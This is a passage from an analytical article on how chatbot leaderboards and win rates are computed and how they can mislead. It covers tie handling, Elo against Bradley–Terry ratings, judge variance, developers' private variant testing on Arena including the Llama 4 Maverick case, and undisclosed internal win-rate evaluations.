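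The extra weight also makes the score noisier, because a few emphatic verdicts account for much of it. A's standard error is 4.2 percentage points when ties count as half and 5.2 under Arena-Hard's rule. Treating the 150 weighted battles as independent would understate the second figure at 3.6 points. A's 95% interval is about 47% to 63% under the first rule and 33% to 54% under the second. Both intervals include 50%, so neither A's lead nor B's is statistically significant.

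### What a tie means

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two models are equally good. But two models can tie because the prompt was easy, because both answers were bad, or because the judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Asking the judge for only a verdict can also produce more ties, as it did in Yorke's comparison.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of Arena votes covering text, search and images, in which 30% to 40% of battles were draws. They took the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. For the four rating systems they tried, leaving the ratings unchanged after a draw made the predictions more accurate by an average of 0.5% to 3.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

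These gains are relative and small. With Elo ratings on the search battles, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Still, if draws showed that two models were equal, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 text battles for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings mattered little, since draws were only 4% to 11% less likely even in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps.

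This weakens the case for treating a tie as a sign of equal strength, but it doesn't settle which rule to use. Tang and colleagues tested systems that update ratings one battle at a time, and the gain may not carry over to a leaderboard that fits all the votes together. The rules also measure different things. Someone who sends prompts like those in the example will get a better answer from A 40% of the time, a worse one 30% of the time, and no noticeable difference otherwise. The 57% covers only the prompts where the choice of model matters. Publishing the counts of wins, losses and ties lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

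A rating model can also give ties their own probability instead of splitting them into wins and losses. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that this fits Arena's votes significantly better.

### Sharing the random numbers

Chat models usually pick each token partly at random, so two copies of the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and one can beat the other by luck. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, removed this luck by giving both models the same random numbers. Models that assign the same probabilities to the next token then pick the same token, so identical copies always tie.

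Tests of the method used six Llama models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and three compressed versions of it. GPT-4o judged their answers to 500 Arena prompts, each repeated with ten sets of random numbers. The original model and its 8-bit version tied 24% more often when they shared the same random numbers.

Using shared random numbers also broke a tie for first place. With separate random numbers, the original model had an average win rate of 38.6% and the 8-bit version 38.3%, too close to rank one above the other. With shared numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first on its own. All of these win rates are below 50% because Corvelo Benz and colleagues count only outright wins.

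They also proved that sharing random numbers can reverse a ranking, no matter how many answers the evaluator collects. Their example has three models and two prompts, and each prompt has one good and one bad possible answer. The first four columns of numbers below come from their example, and the last follows from the same probabilities.

| Model | Good answer to prompt 1 | Good answer to prompt 2 | Wins only, separate numbers | Wins only, shared numbers | Ties as half wins |
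|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% | 50.4% |
| Y | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% | 49.6% |
| Z | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% | 50.0% |

If only wins count in this example, Z comes first with separate numbers and X comes first with shared ones. If ties count as half wins, X comes first either way. Sharing the numbers turns as many wins as losses into ties, which lowers the win rate but leaves the half-win score unchanged. With more than two levels of quality, sharing the numbers could change the half-win scores too.

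The method suits a developer comparing versions of its own model. It needs access to the models' token probabilities and, in its simple form, models that share a vocabulary. It has less effect when the models differ more.

### Updating ratings or fitting them together

Arena's first leaderboard used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both ratings after every battle:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

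The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the win probability that the current ratings imply, and K sets the size of each step.

Because each step starts from the latest ratings, the order of the battles affects the final ratings. With equal starting ratings and K = 4, A finishes more than 80 points ahead of B if its losses come first, then its ties, then its wins, but more than 35 points behind if that order is reversed. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all 100 battles at once and puts A 35 points ahead whatever their order.

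Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, measured how the order of battles affects Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 battles between two models, without ties, and shuffled the same results many times. When the better model had a 60% chance of winning each battle, the ratings were stable. When its chance was close to 50%, a single order could put the wrong model ahead, especially with a large K. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders made them much more stable.

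A small K caused a different problem. In one test with three models, A was slightly better than B and B was much better than C, but A never played C. With K = 1, B finished about 20 points above A even after averaging over 100 orders. B had gained rating points by beating C, and A's rating rose too slowly to catch up. With K = 16, A had the highest average rating.

Human votes showed the same pattern. Flan-T5-XXL, which beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL in 64% of decisive battles, stayed ahead in most settings. Two Dolly models split their battles 51% to 49%, and the leader depended on K and the order of the battles. Averaging over orders can't fully settle which Dolly model is better, because it removes only the noise that Elo adds. Sampling error remains, and even with 1,000 battles, two equally good models could easily split 51% to 49%.

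LMSYS was already averaging Arena's Elo ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the battles when it switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. It had the full history of battles and expected most models to stay the same, so it saw no reason to give recent battles more weight, as Elo does. The old confidence intervals were also too wide because they included the variation from shuffling.

Because the rating method assumes that models don't change, LMSYS also had to decide whether to list versions of the same model separately. It had been combining votes for two versions of GPT-4 under one name. When it separated them, the March version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152.

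Elo has an advantage over Bradley–Terry when models or voters change. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that a continually updated rating can track these changes, although it never settles on a final value. A Bradley–Terry fit does settle, but it doesn't adapt.

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared both methods with Glicko and their Markov chain method. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain method is based on hypothetical voters who move from model to model and tend to move towards the winner of a battle. The study used 244,978 Arena battles, in which some models appeared 30 times as often as others, and 2,858 battles from SLAM, a smaller collection in which models appeared evenly.

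One test took sets of three models where most voters preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and measured how often the final ranking kept that order. Another measured how well three-quarters of the battles could be used to predict each model's number of wins in the rest, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Method | Orders kept (Arena) | Prediction score (Arena) | Prediction score (SLAM) |
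|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

When battles were spread evenly across pairs of models, the rating methods predicted results almost equally well. On Arena's uneven data, Elo predicted best, but Daynauth and colleagues advise against it because its rankings depended too much on the order of battles and on K, the setting that controls how far each result moves a rating. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley–Terry for most others.

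Bradley–Terry's low prediction score on Arena is surprising, because a standard fit reproduces each model's total wins in the data used to fit it and so should be close on a random quarter of the same battles. Daynauth and colleagues attribute this to the lopsided records of strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo. Ties may also be responsible, since the study's Bradley–Terry formula includes only wins and losses. Switching between Elo and Bradley–Terry changed the Arena ranking only modestly (Spearman correlation 0.94).

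### What an error bar leaves out

An ordinary error bar includes variation from sampling battles but not from the choice of judge setup. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimates several sources of variation separately and works out how each one shrinks.

| Source of variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Which battles are in the sample | More battles |
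| Judges disagreeing about particular battles | More battles or more judges |
| The same setup giving different verdicts when rerun | More battles, judges, wordings or reruns |
| A judge favouring one model overall | More judges |
| A wording of the instructions favouring one model overall | More wordings |
| A wording affecting some judges more than others | More judges or more wordings |

Collecting more battles does not reduce the uncertainty in the last three rows. In the running example, A's standard error from sampling is 4.2 points. If changing the judge typically moves the score by 3 points, the combined standard error is √(4.2² + 3²), or 5.2 points. With 10,000 battles, the sampling error falls to 0.4 points, but the combined standard error is still 3.0. Averaging three judges would reduce it to about 1.8.

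Messing tested ordinary error bars on 4,676 Arena battles. Three model judges each scored every battle with five versions of the instructions, making 15 setups. A 95% interval from one setup should contain the average of all 15 about 95% of the time. It came reasonably close with 100 battles, but with 2,000 it contained the average only 78% of the time, because the interval narrowed around that one setup's result as the sample grew. Messing's corrected interval contained the average at least 95% of the time at every sample size.

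The ordinary interval is adequate for the claim "GPT-4.1, with these instructions, prefers A". It is too narrow for "A gives better answers", because that claim should hold with other judges too. The corrected interval allows for judges and wordings outside the test, so it is wider than necessary for a claim about the average of those 15 setups.

The difference also affects how much a developer can gain by picking a lucky result. Messing estimated how many rating points a developer would gain on average by making 27 attempts with equally good models and publishing the best. The estimate assumes that the developer can exploit differences between judge setups as well as between samples of votes.

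| Source of verdicts | About 163 battles per model | 3,464 battles per model (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 points | 10 points |
| One judge setup | 56 points | 41 points |
| Average of 15 judge setups | 32 points | 7 points |

With more battles, most of the gain disappears for human votes and for the average of 15 setups, but nearly three-quarters of it remains for a single setup.

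The biggest source of variation differs between benchmarks. On AILuminate, where judges decide whether answers are safe, differences between the judges' overall verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Raising the cost to 120 times the original, mostly through reruns, cut the standard error by only another 5%. These shares come from 141 answers to safety prompts, so they may not apply to win rates. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variation lies before spending the full budget.

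Averaging setups also made verdicts on individual Arena battles agree more often with the human votes, especially when judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 instead of comparing the two answers directly. Agreement rose from 67.0% with a single judge to 72.5% with the average when judges gave scores, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared answers directly.

### From intervals to ranks

Arena uses its error bars to decide which models share a rank. In November 2025, Arena wrote that it had always published confidence intervals with its scores and shown the ties they imply. Under the rule in Chiang and colleagues' 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The table applies this rule to five invented models.

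| Model | Score | 95% interval | Intervals entirely above | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1210 | 1200–1220 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1205 | 1195–1215 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1191 | 1184–1198 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 1190 | 1160–1220 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 1176 | 1170–1182 | 3 | 4 |

R has a higher score than S, but they share first place because S has fewer votes and a wider interval. If more votes left S's score unchanged but narrowed its interval to 1183–1197, S would drop to second place. Under this rule, a new model can rank higher just because its score is uncertain.

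Two models that share a place may still differ in quality. If their scores have independent standard errors of 5 points each, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches about 20 points, but a gap of about 14 is already significant in the usual test. Under a rule that ties models with overlapping intervals, two models 15 points apart could therefore share first place even though the difference between them is significant.

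Readers can test some of these choices with *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind LMArena's leaderboards, which calculates Bradley–Terry ratings and confidence intervals from the votes that the site releases. They can drop the ties or change the rank rule and see which models change position.

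## What does a developer gain by testing many variants in private?

A developer often trains several slightly different versions of a new chat model. A crowd arena may let it enter all of them anonymously, as private variants, to see how real voters rate each one before it chooses which to release. The top-rated version usually leads partly by luck and partly because arena voters like it best. Luck and voter preference affect its rating differently once the model is public, and most of the argument about private testing comes from confusing the two.

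### The two Mavericks

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In its launch post, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on LMArena (now called Arena). That rating put it in second place. However, the experimental version was a different model from the one Meta had released.

Nathan Lambert wrote in *Llama 4*, from his AI models newsletter Interconnects, that many people had already commented that the model behaved very differently on the arena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. He called the announcement sneaky and criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result.

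The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced Arena's response on April 8. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. It said Meta had interpreted Arena's policy differently from what Arena expected of developers, and should have made clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised to suit human preferences. Arena also said it was updating its rules.

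In the published battles, the customised experimental version gave consistently longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version entered the leaderboard a few days later in 32nd place. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* reports that it ranked behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

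Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that the one it entered in the arena was optimised for chat. Despite its title, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", although nothing on the leaderboard indicated that the result did not apply to the free model.

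The released model also ranked well below second on tests that don't depend on voters. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, it ranked 15th of 101 models at the time on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. The index and the arena cover different sets of models, so 15th and 32nd are not directly comparable. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the 1417 rating as a marketing claim and separates it from the benchmark results Meta published with the model.

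The fall of 30 places suggests how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for arena voters. It is weak evidence about the role of luck, because the two entries were different models.

### Counting the private variants

Meta had tried other versions besides the experimental Maverick. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran a script on the arena that collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. In each battle, the script asked the two anonymous models who they were. Many replied with something like "Llama, trained by Meta", which linked the model's label to a developer. The script then asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

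Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found only one each from xAI and the start-up Reka, and none from universities. In a separate check of the leaderboard for questions about images, they found another 16 from Meta. They could not link 14 other anonymous models to any developer.

Chat models can misidentify themselves, as some of Arena's own experimental models did when they identified themselves as ChatGPT. The evidence is stronger for some of the 27 variants attributed to Meta than for others. The variant "kronus" named Meta as its developer in 73 responses, but seven others, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", did so in only one to four responses each. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some of their attributions may be wrong.

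The count could also be too low. The script captured only a small sample of battles, and it ran just before Meta's launch, so it would have missed developers who did most of their testing at other times. Testing in parallel would explain some odd sequences at the top of the leaderboard. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google took it back a day later with another version. Singh and colleagues doubt that a company could develop two such models in a week.

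Whether every developer had the same opportunity is disputed. Singh and colleagues say that only a few preferred companies knew they could test many variants. Some of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes with those companies. The researchers say they learned about the practice in November 2024 while asking Arena why one of their models appeared so rarely.

In its reply, Arena said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Larger companies submitted more because they developed more models. Since January 2025, Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself, including image models, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

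The nine models are good evidence that Cohere had access to private testing by 2025, but not that everyone knew about it earlier. Cohere had submitted no private variants before that year, and several of the nine were for Singh and colleagues' own experiments. Arena also promised that its next policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy was unclear on this.

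### Two tests on the live site

Arena did not publish the ratings of Meta's discarded variants, so outsiders could not tell how much Meta had gained by choosing among them. Singh and colleagues therefore tried the same thing on a small scale with Cohere's Aya Vision models. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of the 8-billion-parameter version without telling Arena they were identical. They also entered two different variants of the 32-billion-parameter version, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests.

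| Entries | Ratings | Gap | Implied win rate for the higher-rated entry | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies (8B) | 1069 and 1052 | 17 points | 52.4% | 4 |
| Different variants (32B) | 1097 and 1059 | 38 points | 55.5% | 9 |

Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had left out the confidence intervals. It gave the identical copies' ratings as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of about 20, so the intervals overlap widely. Arena concluded that the difference was statistical noise.

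The arithmetic supports Arena on this point. Margins of 27 and 20 points correspond to standard errors of about 14 and 10, so the standard error of the difference is about 17. With errors this large, the scores of two identical models should differ by about 14 points on average, and these two differed by 15 or 17.

But Singh and colleagues chose identical copies so that any difference in their ratings would be noise. If a developer enters the same model twice and keeps the better result, the model's rating will be about 7 points too high on average. Overlapping intervals don't prevent this, because the developer can still publish the higher rating.

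The larger gap, 38 points, is harder to interpret without intervals. If the intervals were as wide as those for the smaller models, the gap would be about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to be significant. Singh and colleagues also describe the two ratings as the extremes of what they observed, so a typical pair of finalists might be closer together.

### How much luck is worth

The expected gain from luck depends on two things: how imprecise each rating is, and how many variants the developer can choose from.

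For n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a win rate is 0.5 ÷ √n. Near 50%, each rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. Dividing the first number by the second gives the standard error of the rating:

0.5 ÷ √n ÷ 0.00144 ≈ 347 ÷ √n points

That is about 11 points with 1,000 votes and 6.3 points with 3,000. (The formula treats the opponents' ratings as known and ignores ties.)

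Picking the highest-rated of several identical variants overstates performance, just as picking a model's best prompt category after seeing the results does. The top rating is too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Identical variants tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
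| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The first few variants add the most. Going from one variant to ten adds 17 points with 1,000 votes each, while going from ten to 50 adds only another 8. A rating 22 points too high makes a model that should win 50% of its battles look like it should win about 53%. That difference is small to a user, but four other models ranked between Singh and colleagues' identical copies, which were 17 points apart.

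Singh and colleagues calculated a gain of 17.7 points, not 14, for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. They multiplied the standard error by √(2 ln N), a common approximation that is noticeably too high when N is this small. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points in the same situation.

Ties could account for most of the remaining difference. If 30% to 40% of battles are ties, as in the Arena votes that Tang and colleagues studied, and each tie counts as half a win, the standard error falls by 16% to 23%. The expected gain is then 11 or 12 points. Messing's estimate for human votes is similar, at 10 points from 27 attempts.

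So the two sides are only a few points apart on how much luck adds to a developer's score. They disagree much more about whether that advantage lasts and whether anything else contributes to the gain.

### What new votes do

Once a developer has chosen a variant, later votes on it are no longer selected for being favourable. If Arena adds m new votes to the n from private testing, the expected gain shrinks to

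original gain × n ÷ (n + m)

Take the best of 27 identical variants with 1,000 votes each, which starts out 22 points too high.

| New votes after selection | Remaining gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22 points |
| 1,000 | 11 points |
| 3,000 | 5.5 points |
| 9,000 | 2.2 points |

The gain approaches zero but never reaches it, because the lucky votes stay in the total. Counting only the new votes would remove the gain immediately, but the rating would be less precise at first, since the earlier votes also contain real information about the model.

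Arena is therefore right that this kind of bias fades quickly on a busy site. But the bias is largest when the model launches, which is when the developer announces the rating and journalists report it. At the time, Arena announced the ratings of privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes. With that many votes for each of 27 identical variants, the highest rating would be about 16 points too high on launch day.

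In response to the criticism, Arena planned to mark such ratings as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 more votes after its release. By then, the 16 points would have fallen to 8. The label was to apply only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, so a developer that tested exactly ten could still expect an unlabeled gain of about 12 points at launch.

New votes help only if they go to the model the developer releases. No number of votes on the experimental Maverick would have corrected anyone's impression of the downloadable version.

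### When the variants really differ

Developers have little reason to test identical copies of a model. The variants they test differ in training data or settings, so some are better than others at winning arena battles. Part of the highest-rated variant's lead therefore reflects a real difference, and that part will remain as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues simulated this by drawing the variants' true ratings at random around an average of 1200. The main text of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but an appendix, referring to the same chart, reports 50 points from 20 variants. The two results cannot both be right, because 20 variants should gain more than ten when the spread of ratings is the same. Neither figure appears in their NeurIPS 2025 abstract or conference slides.

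Both gains depend on how far apart Singh and colleagues assumed the variants to be, as Arena pointed out, and neither was measured on the arena. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between their ratings, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. The 38-point gap between the two Aya Vision variants would be typical of a standard deviation of around 30, after allowing for noise. That makes the 50-point gain more believable, but a single pair of models is very weak evidence.

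For any assumed spread, the winner's lead over the average variant can be divided into luck and real strength. The share due to luck is

(standard error)² ÷ ((standard error)² + (true spread)²)

where the true spread is the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings.

| Variants tested | True spread | Winner's apparent lead | Due to luck | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, with 1,000 votes each | 0 points | 22 points | 22 points | 0 points |
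| 27, with 1,000 votes each | 20 points | 46 points | 11 points | 35 points |
| 27, with 1,000 votes each | 40 points | 83 points | 6 points | 77 points |
| 50, with 3,000 votes each | 0 points | 14 points | 14 points | 0 points |
| 50, with 3,000 votes each | 20 points | 47 points | 4 points | 43 points |
| 50, with 3,000 votes each | 40 points | 91 points | 2 points | 89 points |

The more the variants differ in quality, the larger the winner's lead and the smaller the share of that lead due to luck. When the differences are large, the best variant usually wins even if the votes are noisy.

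Singh and colleagues call the whole lead selection bias and say that, when variants differ, it does not vanish no matter how many votes they get. Their approximation puts the lead in the fifth row of the table at about 56 points. The lead does persist, but "bias" is a confusing word for most of it. In that example, about 43 of the 47 points would remain after a million new votes, because arena voters really prefer the chosen variant to the average one.

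In another of their simulations, developer A's models have a lower average rating than developer B's, but A tests many variants while B submits just one. Suppose that A's variants average 1200 and B's average 1220, and that the true ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. If A tests ten variants with enough votes to make luck negligible, its best should have a true rating of about 1231. B's single untested variant should have a rating of 1220 on average, so A's model ranks higher.

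This ranking is accurate as a comparison of how much arena voters like the two released models, but it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that A is better at building models. B could have released a model rated about 1251 if it had also tested ten variants, so it has good reason to complain if only A knew that developers could do this.

### Is choosing the voters' favourite a fault?

Arena argues that any substantial gain from private testing has to come from a better model, and that helping developers to find their best model "is a good thing". Thousands of votes from outside the company are probably a better guide for choosing between candidates than the opinions of the developer's own staff. If the developer then releases the winner, users get a model that people prefer.

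Choosing between versions based on test results is also normal in machine learning. But researchers usually choose the version on one set of data and report its score on another, so that the choice can't inflate the score. On the arena, votes from the same crowd determine both the choice and the score. New votes are only partly fresh data. The earlier luck doesn't carry over, but the new voters have much the same tastes and send much the same kinds of prompts as the old ones.

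This matters if arena voters like things that other users don't value. Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) gives the examples of bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, which tend to do well there but aren't necessarily better. Singh and colleagues write that a developer's final candidates are often about equally good overall but strong at different tasks, so a clear lead on the arena can decide which one the developer releases, even if another would have suited its customers better.

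Much of the gain might be specific to the arena. Suppose, for example, that each variant's rating is the sum of two unrelated parts: general quality, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and fit to arena voters' tastes, with a standard deviation of 16. The ratings then have a standard deviation of 20. With unlimited votes, the best of 27 variants should be 40 points above the average, with about 14 of those points coming from general quality and 26 from fit to arena tastes. All 40 would remain however many new votes the arena collected, but a user who didn't share those tastes would benefit from only 14.

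Even in this example, the user is better off than with a variant chosen at random, which supports Arena's position. But the developer might release a variant of below-average general quality if improving one of the two parts worsened the other, for instance if training a model to write longer, more cheerful answers also made it less accurate. Private testing also gives a developer more arena prompts, which it can use to train the next version.

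Nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from better general quality and how much from matching arena voters' tastes. The Maverick case suggests that matching those tastes can help a lot, since the experimental version fell in the ranking once LMArena adjusted for style and tone. But the case is a poor test of private selection in general, because Meta did not release the variant that voters had liked. Arena's argument that users benefit from the selection doesn't apply when they can't get the selected model.

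In its first response to Singh and colleagues, which Willison quotes, Arena said that it publishes only the rating of the model a developer releases, so that developers can't simply report their highest test result. Maverick's published rating seems inconsistent with this rule, because it belonged to a model that Meta had not released. The rule stops developers from attaching their best rating to a different model. Willison's main objection is that even developers who follow it can see all the ratings before choosing which model to release, and so can release the one rated highest.

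Disclosing private test results would help whichever view of voters' tastes is right. Singh and colleagues want Arena to permanently list the ratings of all tested variants on the leaderboard and limit how many each developer can test. Willison asks for a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants tested and their ratings.

Those numbers would let readers estimate how much of the winner's lead was due to luck. With 27 variants and 1,000 votes each, noise alone would give the ratings a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the observed standard deviation were 12 points, more than 80% of the lead would probably be luck. If it were 40, more than 90% would probably be real, and readers could then consider whether the winner was also better at the tasks they cared about.

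## What can outsiders learn from a win rate on unreleased prompts?

When a developer measures a win rate on its own unreleased prompts, outsiders have only the number and whatever the developer disclosed about it, which can be a page of method or a single sentence. They lack the check that a crowd arena offers, where votes can keep coming in after a model's release and a rating that was high by luck eventually falls.

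### Five announced win rates

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta compared its largest Llama 3 model with three competitors on about 7,000 prompts. It aimed for 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard prompts, and reported results separately for each capability, such as coding or Hindi. Cohere ran a smaller test of the same kind for *Command A* (2025), with 350 general, 150 reasoning and 300 coding prompts.

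Launch posts usually contain less detail. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) lists win rates of 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% over GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that experts preferred GPT-5 pro to GPT-5 thinking, the standard reasoning version, 67.8% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports a win rate of 64.78% over the company's previous model, from two weeks of blind comparisons on live traffic. The table shows what each paper or post disclosed.

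| | Llama 3 | Command A | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 pro | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Collected to fit a list of categories | Mostly new, written by annotators | Not described | "Economically valuable" reasoning tasks | Live user traffic |
| Number | About 7,000 | About 800 per opponent | Not given | Over 1,000 | Not given |
| Judges | Human annotators | About 65 annotators per opponent | "Human testers" | Outside experts | Not stated, presumably users |
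| Opponent and settings | Three named models, through their APIs | Five named models, most with the API used | GPT-4o, no settings | GPT-5 thinking, no settings | Previous model, no settings |
| Ties | Left out | Half a win | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Error bars | 95% intervals | None | None | None | None |

When a developer gives the number of prompts, readers can work out rough error bars. Command A's standard errors are about 2.7 points on general prompts, 4.1 on reasoning and 2.9 on coding. Its 50.4% against GPT-4o on general prompts is therefore a draw, and its 54.7% against DeepSeek V3 on coding could easily be due to chance. Its 30.7% against GPT-4.5 on reasoning is a clear loss. GPT-5 pro's win rate would have an interval of about 65% to 71% if it came from 1,000 prompts with one verdict each.

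Outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence is behind GPT-4.5's 56.8% win rate, because the number of queries wasn't published. That rate would be weak evidence of a real preference on 100 queries and very strong evidence on 1,000. The two decimal places in Grok 4.1's 64.78% don't show that the estimate is precise, since it would take about 23 million comparisons to bring the standard error down to 0.01 points. Anthropic gave a rounded figure in *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, writing that early users of its coding tool preferred the new model to Sonnet 4.5 "roughly 70% of the time".

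The tie rule can matter even when the developer discloses it. Meta's annotators used a seven-point scale, and Meta counted a win only when they rated one answer "better" or "much better". It did not explain how it treated answers rated "slightly better". Suppose that on 100 prompts the annotators clearly prefer model A on 20 and model B on 10, slightly prefer A on 15 and B on 35, and call the rest even. Excluding ties, A's win rate is 67% if slight preferences count as ties, but 44% if they count as wins. Cohere pooled slight and strong preferences and found that using the full scale did not change its rankings.

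Outsiders also can't tell from the win rate what settings the opponent used. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gave ChatGPT the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) as its own model. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points by telling it, among other things, to check its files for formatting errors. A developer could gain about as much by tuning its own model's instructions and leaving the opponent on default settings.

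### What stays hidden without the prompts

Meta acknowledged part of the problem in its Llama 3 paper. It did not name the competitors in its internal safety tests because outsiders could not reproduce the results. It did name the competitors in its human preference tests, although it had not released those prompts either.

Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how far the choice of tasks favoured the developer's model. Cohere measured a prompt's complexity by the number of separate requests in it, so a summary with a length limit scored two. It then filtered the prompts with one of its earlier models. Annotators particularly liked how well Command A followed requests for a certain format or style, a strength that many-part prompts would tend to reward. Cohere had a good reason to want such prompts, because its business customers send them. But a reader can't count the formatting requests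 or recalculate the win rate with those prompts excluded.

Overlap with training data is just as hard to check. Meta kept its prompts from the teams that trained the model, and Cohere had annotators write new ones partly so that competitors would not have seen them. Readers have to rely on both companies' claims about how well this worked. A developer can also train towards its own test without copying any prompts. Meta found that tone, structure and length heavily influenced its annotators, and wrote that it was optimising for them in training.

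Comparisons that a developer ran but didn't report are the hardest to detect. Cohere had people evaluate its "most promising model candidates" and published scores for one earlier version, which won 30.0% of coding comparisons with GPT-4o, and for the final model, which won 46.8%. Few developers publish even this much. xAI tested several "preliminary" builds of Grok 4.1, and readers can't tell whether the 64.78% win rate is the average across those builds, the last build's result or the best result. If it is the best result, it is probably too high for the same reason that the top rating among private variants is.

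Results that go against the developer are easier to believe. Cohere had little to gain from choosing prompts on which Command A would lose to GPT-4.5, and OpenAI had little to gain from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 coming first on GDPval.

### Training on data that resembles the test

Singh and colleagues tested how much a model gains from training on data from the same source as the test. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, varying the share of examples taken from arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, whose prompts also come from the arena. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

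| Share of arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and most of the gain came with the first 30% of arena data. Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gain was specific to the arena. The scores are limited evidence for this, because training on conversations could make a model better at chat in general without helping it on multiple-choice questions. A win rate on chat prompts from a different source would have been a better comparison.

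Some of the gain may come from repeated prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the December prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues presented the result as a gain of up to 112% from arena data. Arena objected to this presentation and argued that the experiment is not evidence about its leaderboard, because Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and a model judge. Arena is right that the experiment can't show how many rating points a developer would gain from the same training.

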